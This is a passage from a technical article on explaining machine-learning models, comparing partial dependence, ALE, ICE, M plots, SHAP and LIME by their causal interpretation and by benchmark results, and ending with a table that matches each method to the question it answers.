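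This reading requires that the feature and its mediators have no common cause and that the mediators don't influence the feature. If two features are dependent, the dependence must therefore come from the first influencing the second. But PD can be read as a total effect only if the first doesn't influence the second, so at most one of the two readings can be valid for dependent features.

Suppose the true law that produces the outcome is f, the product of the two normal features, and r is again 0.8. The effect of changing x₁ then depends on how the features are causally related. If a common cause links them, or if x₂ influences x₁, setting x₁ to 2 instead of 0 doesn't change x₂. The average outcome stays the same, as the PD curve shows. If x₁ influences x₂, the same action raises x₂ by 1.6 on average and the outcome by 3.2, as the M plot shows. ALE gives the direct half of this increase,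 1.6, and the other half comes through x₂. The data and the function are identical in both cases, so an analyst can't use them to tell which answer is right, even with more data.

The difficulty remains even when features are independent. In another of Zhao's examples, x₁ and x₂ are independent random signs, +1 or −1, and the model is f = x₂, so all three curves for x₁ are flat. But x₂ may itself be the product of x₁ and a hidden sign. Reversing x₁ in the world would then reverse every prediction, although the average prediction would stay at zero.

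If the causal links between the features are known, the plot can account for them. In a set of slides, Loftus distinguishes what a model does with a feature from how the model depends on it, and presents causal dependence plots as a generalisation of PD. Such a plot can show how the model's prediction changes when one feature changes and the features it influences respond. In a model of graduates' salaries, for instance, raising parental income could also raise school funding. The curve is reliable only if the assumed causal links are right, but those assumptions are at least explicit.

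### Testing curves by rebuilding the model

The outcome of a comparative test also depends on what it measures. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* turns each explanation into a predictor by adding up its curves, then measures how much of the variance in the model's predictions this sum reproduces on held-out data. If the features are independent, the sum of PD curves is provably the best possible sum of single-feature functions. A gain from fitted coefficients is therefore a sign of dependence between features.

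The table breaks this relative gain down by type of model, in per cent, for synthetic data with eight features.

| Correlation | Gradient boosting | Random forest | Neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (five designs) | −0.1 to 0.3 | −4.1 to −1.5 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −0.4 to 0.1 |
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.60 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 18.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.85 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 59.0 | 38.0 |

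At a correlation of 0.85, the unadjusted PD curves reproduced about 90 per cent of the variance for the two tree-based models but only 54 per cent for the neural network. A plausible reason is that tree-based models can't predict outside the range of their training responses, even when they extrapolate. The forest's gains were negative under independence, so each type of model needs its own baseline before a gain counts as a warning.

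The comparison on 13 real datasets covers more methods. It gets curves from SHAP and LIME by averaging the attributions of data points with similar feature values. Averaging the model's predictions in the same way produces M plots.

| Curves | Variance reproduced, added up as they are | With fitted coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 70.2% | 80.5% |
| ALE | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| SHAP | 79.8% | 82.3% |
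| LIME | 54.0% | 76.2% |
| M plots | – | 78.1% |

The small gap between PD and ALE could easily be due to chance. SHAP did better than PD on 12 of the 13 datasets, but slightly worse on all five synthetic designs with independent features. LIME improved most with fitted coefficients because its weights were too small overall.

The table excludes a fourteenth dataset because one model's PD curves failed so badly there that they dominated every average. This limits the table's evidence about PD because, as the paper acknowledges, it removed the clearest real example of PD failing. The paper also used a single setting for the number of intervals and bins.

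The larger limitation is that this score applies only to the second question, how f behaves on realistic inputs. In the product example with r = 0.8, the sum of the two ALE curves reproduces 92 per cent of the variance, close to the 95 per cent that the best possible pair of curves would reach, while the sum of the two PD curves reproduces none. That is a good reason to prefer ALE for summarising predictions on data like these, but it doesn't make PD wrong about what happens when someone sets x₁ to the same value everywhere. The score also can't be used to settle the dispute over SHAP, because when two features are always equal, splitting the credit between them predicts just as well as giving all of it to the one the model uses.

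### Testing explanations on additive models

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) ask the first question instead. They built models as sums of known parts, so the correct contribution of each part is available for every prediction. When a part involves several features, the test compares their combined contribution. The error is the cosine distance between the correct and reported contributions, which is 0 if the two lists are proportional and 1 if they are unrelated.

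On 2,000 synthetic models, every method became less accurate as the number of features and the complexity of their interactions grew, but SHAP remained the most accurate. On three real tabular datasets, SHAP's error was at most 0.003, compared with 0.06 to 0.95 for LIME and 0.28 to 0.82 for PD. The study did not include ALE.

The PD scores are surprising, because PD recovers the parts of an additive model exactly, apart from a vertical shift. That shift may explain some of the error. Suppose two parts contribute 6 and −4 to a prediction, and their averages over the data are 5 and −5. An uncentred PD curve includes the other part's average, so the two curves would give 1 and 1. Their cosine distance from the true contributions would be 0.80, although both curves have the right shape. The scores are therefore weak evidence against using PD to see the shape of an effect.

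SHAPR, a version of SHAP that accounts for dependence between features, also did worse than ordinary SHAP, with errors of 0.11 and 0.21 on the Boston data. But the correct answers in this test come from the parts of f, while SHAPR is designed to be true to the data. This comparison shows why Raskutti and colleagues warn against benchmarking methods against each other unless they target the same notion of relevance.

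Carmichael and Scheirer also checked whether explanations that reproduce the predictions well get the contributions right. The rank correlation between these two kinds of accuracy ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across seven combinations of dataset and model. A high score in the rebuilding test therefore doesn't guarantee that the individual curves describe f correctly.

### Matching the method to the question

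| Question | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| What does f return, on average, if one input takes the same value in every row? | PD | Predictions for combinations the model never saw |
| How would f's prediction for one case change? | ICE curve | The same, especially far from the case's own value |
| Do cases respond in opposite directions? | ICE curves, then regional curves | Too few data points in each region |
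| How does f respond to small changes in realistic inputs? | ALE | Reading the whole curve as one large change for a single case |
| How do f's predictions differ between groups with different values of the feature? | M plot | Crediting the feature with the effects of others |
| Which features carry information about the outcome? | Conditional SHAP values, or a model that spreads its weights | Taking credit as proof that the model uses the feature |
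| What would happen to the outcome if someone changed the feature? | PD, with common causes in the model and mediators left out | Common causes that nobody measured |
| How much of that effect is direct? | PD or ICE curves, with the mediators in the model | Common causes of a mediator and the outcome |
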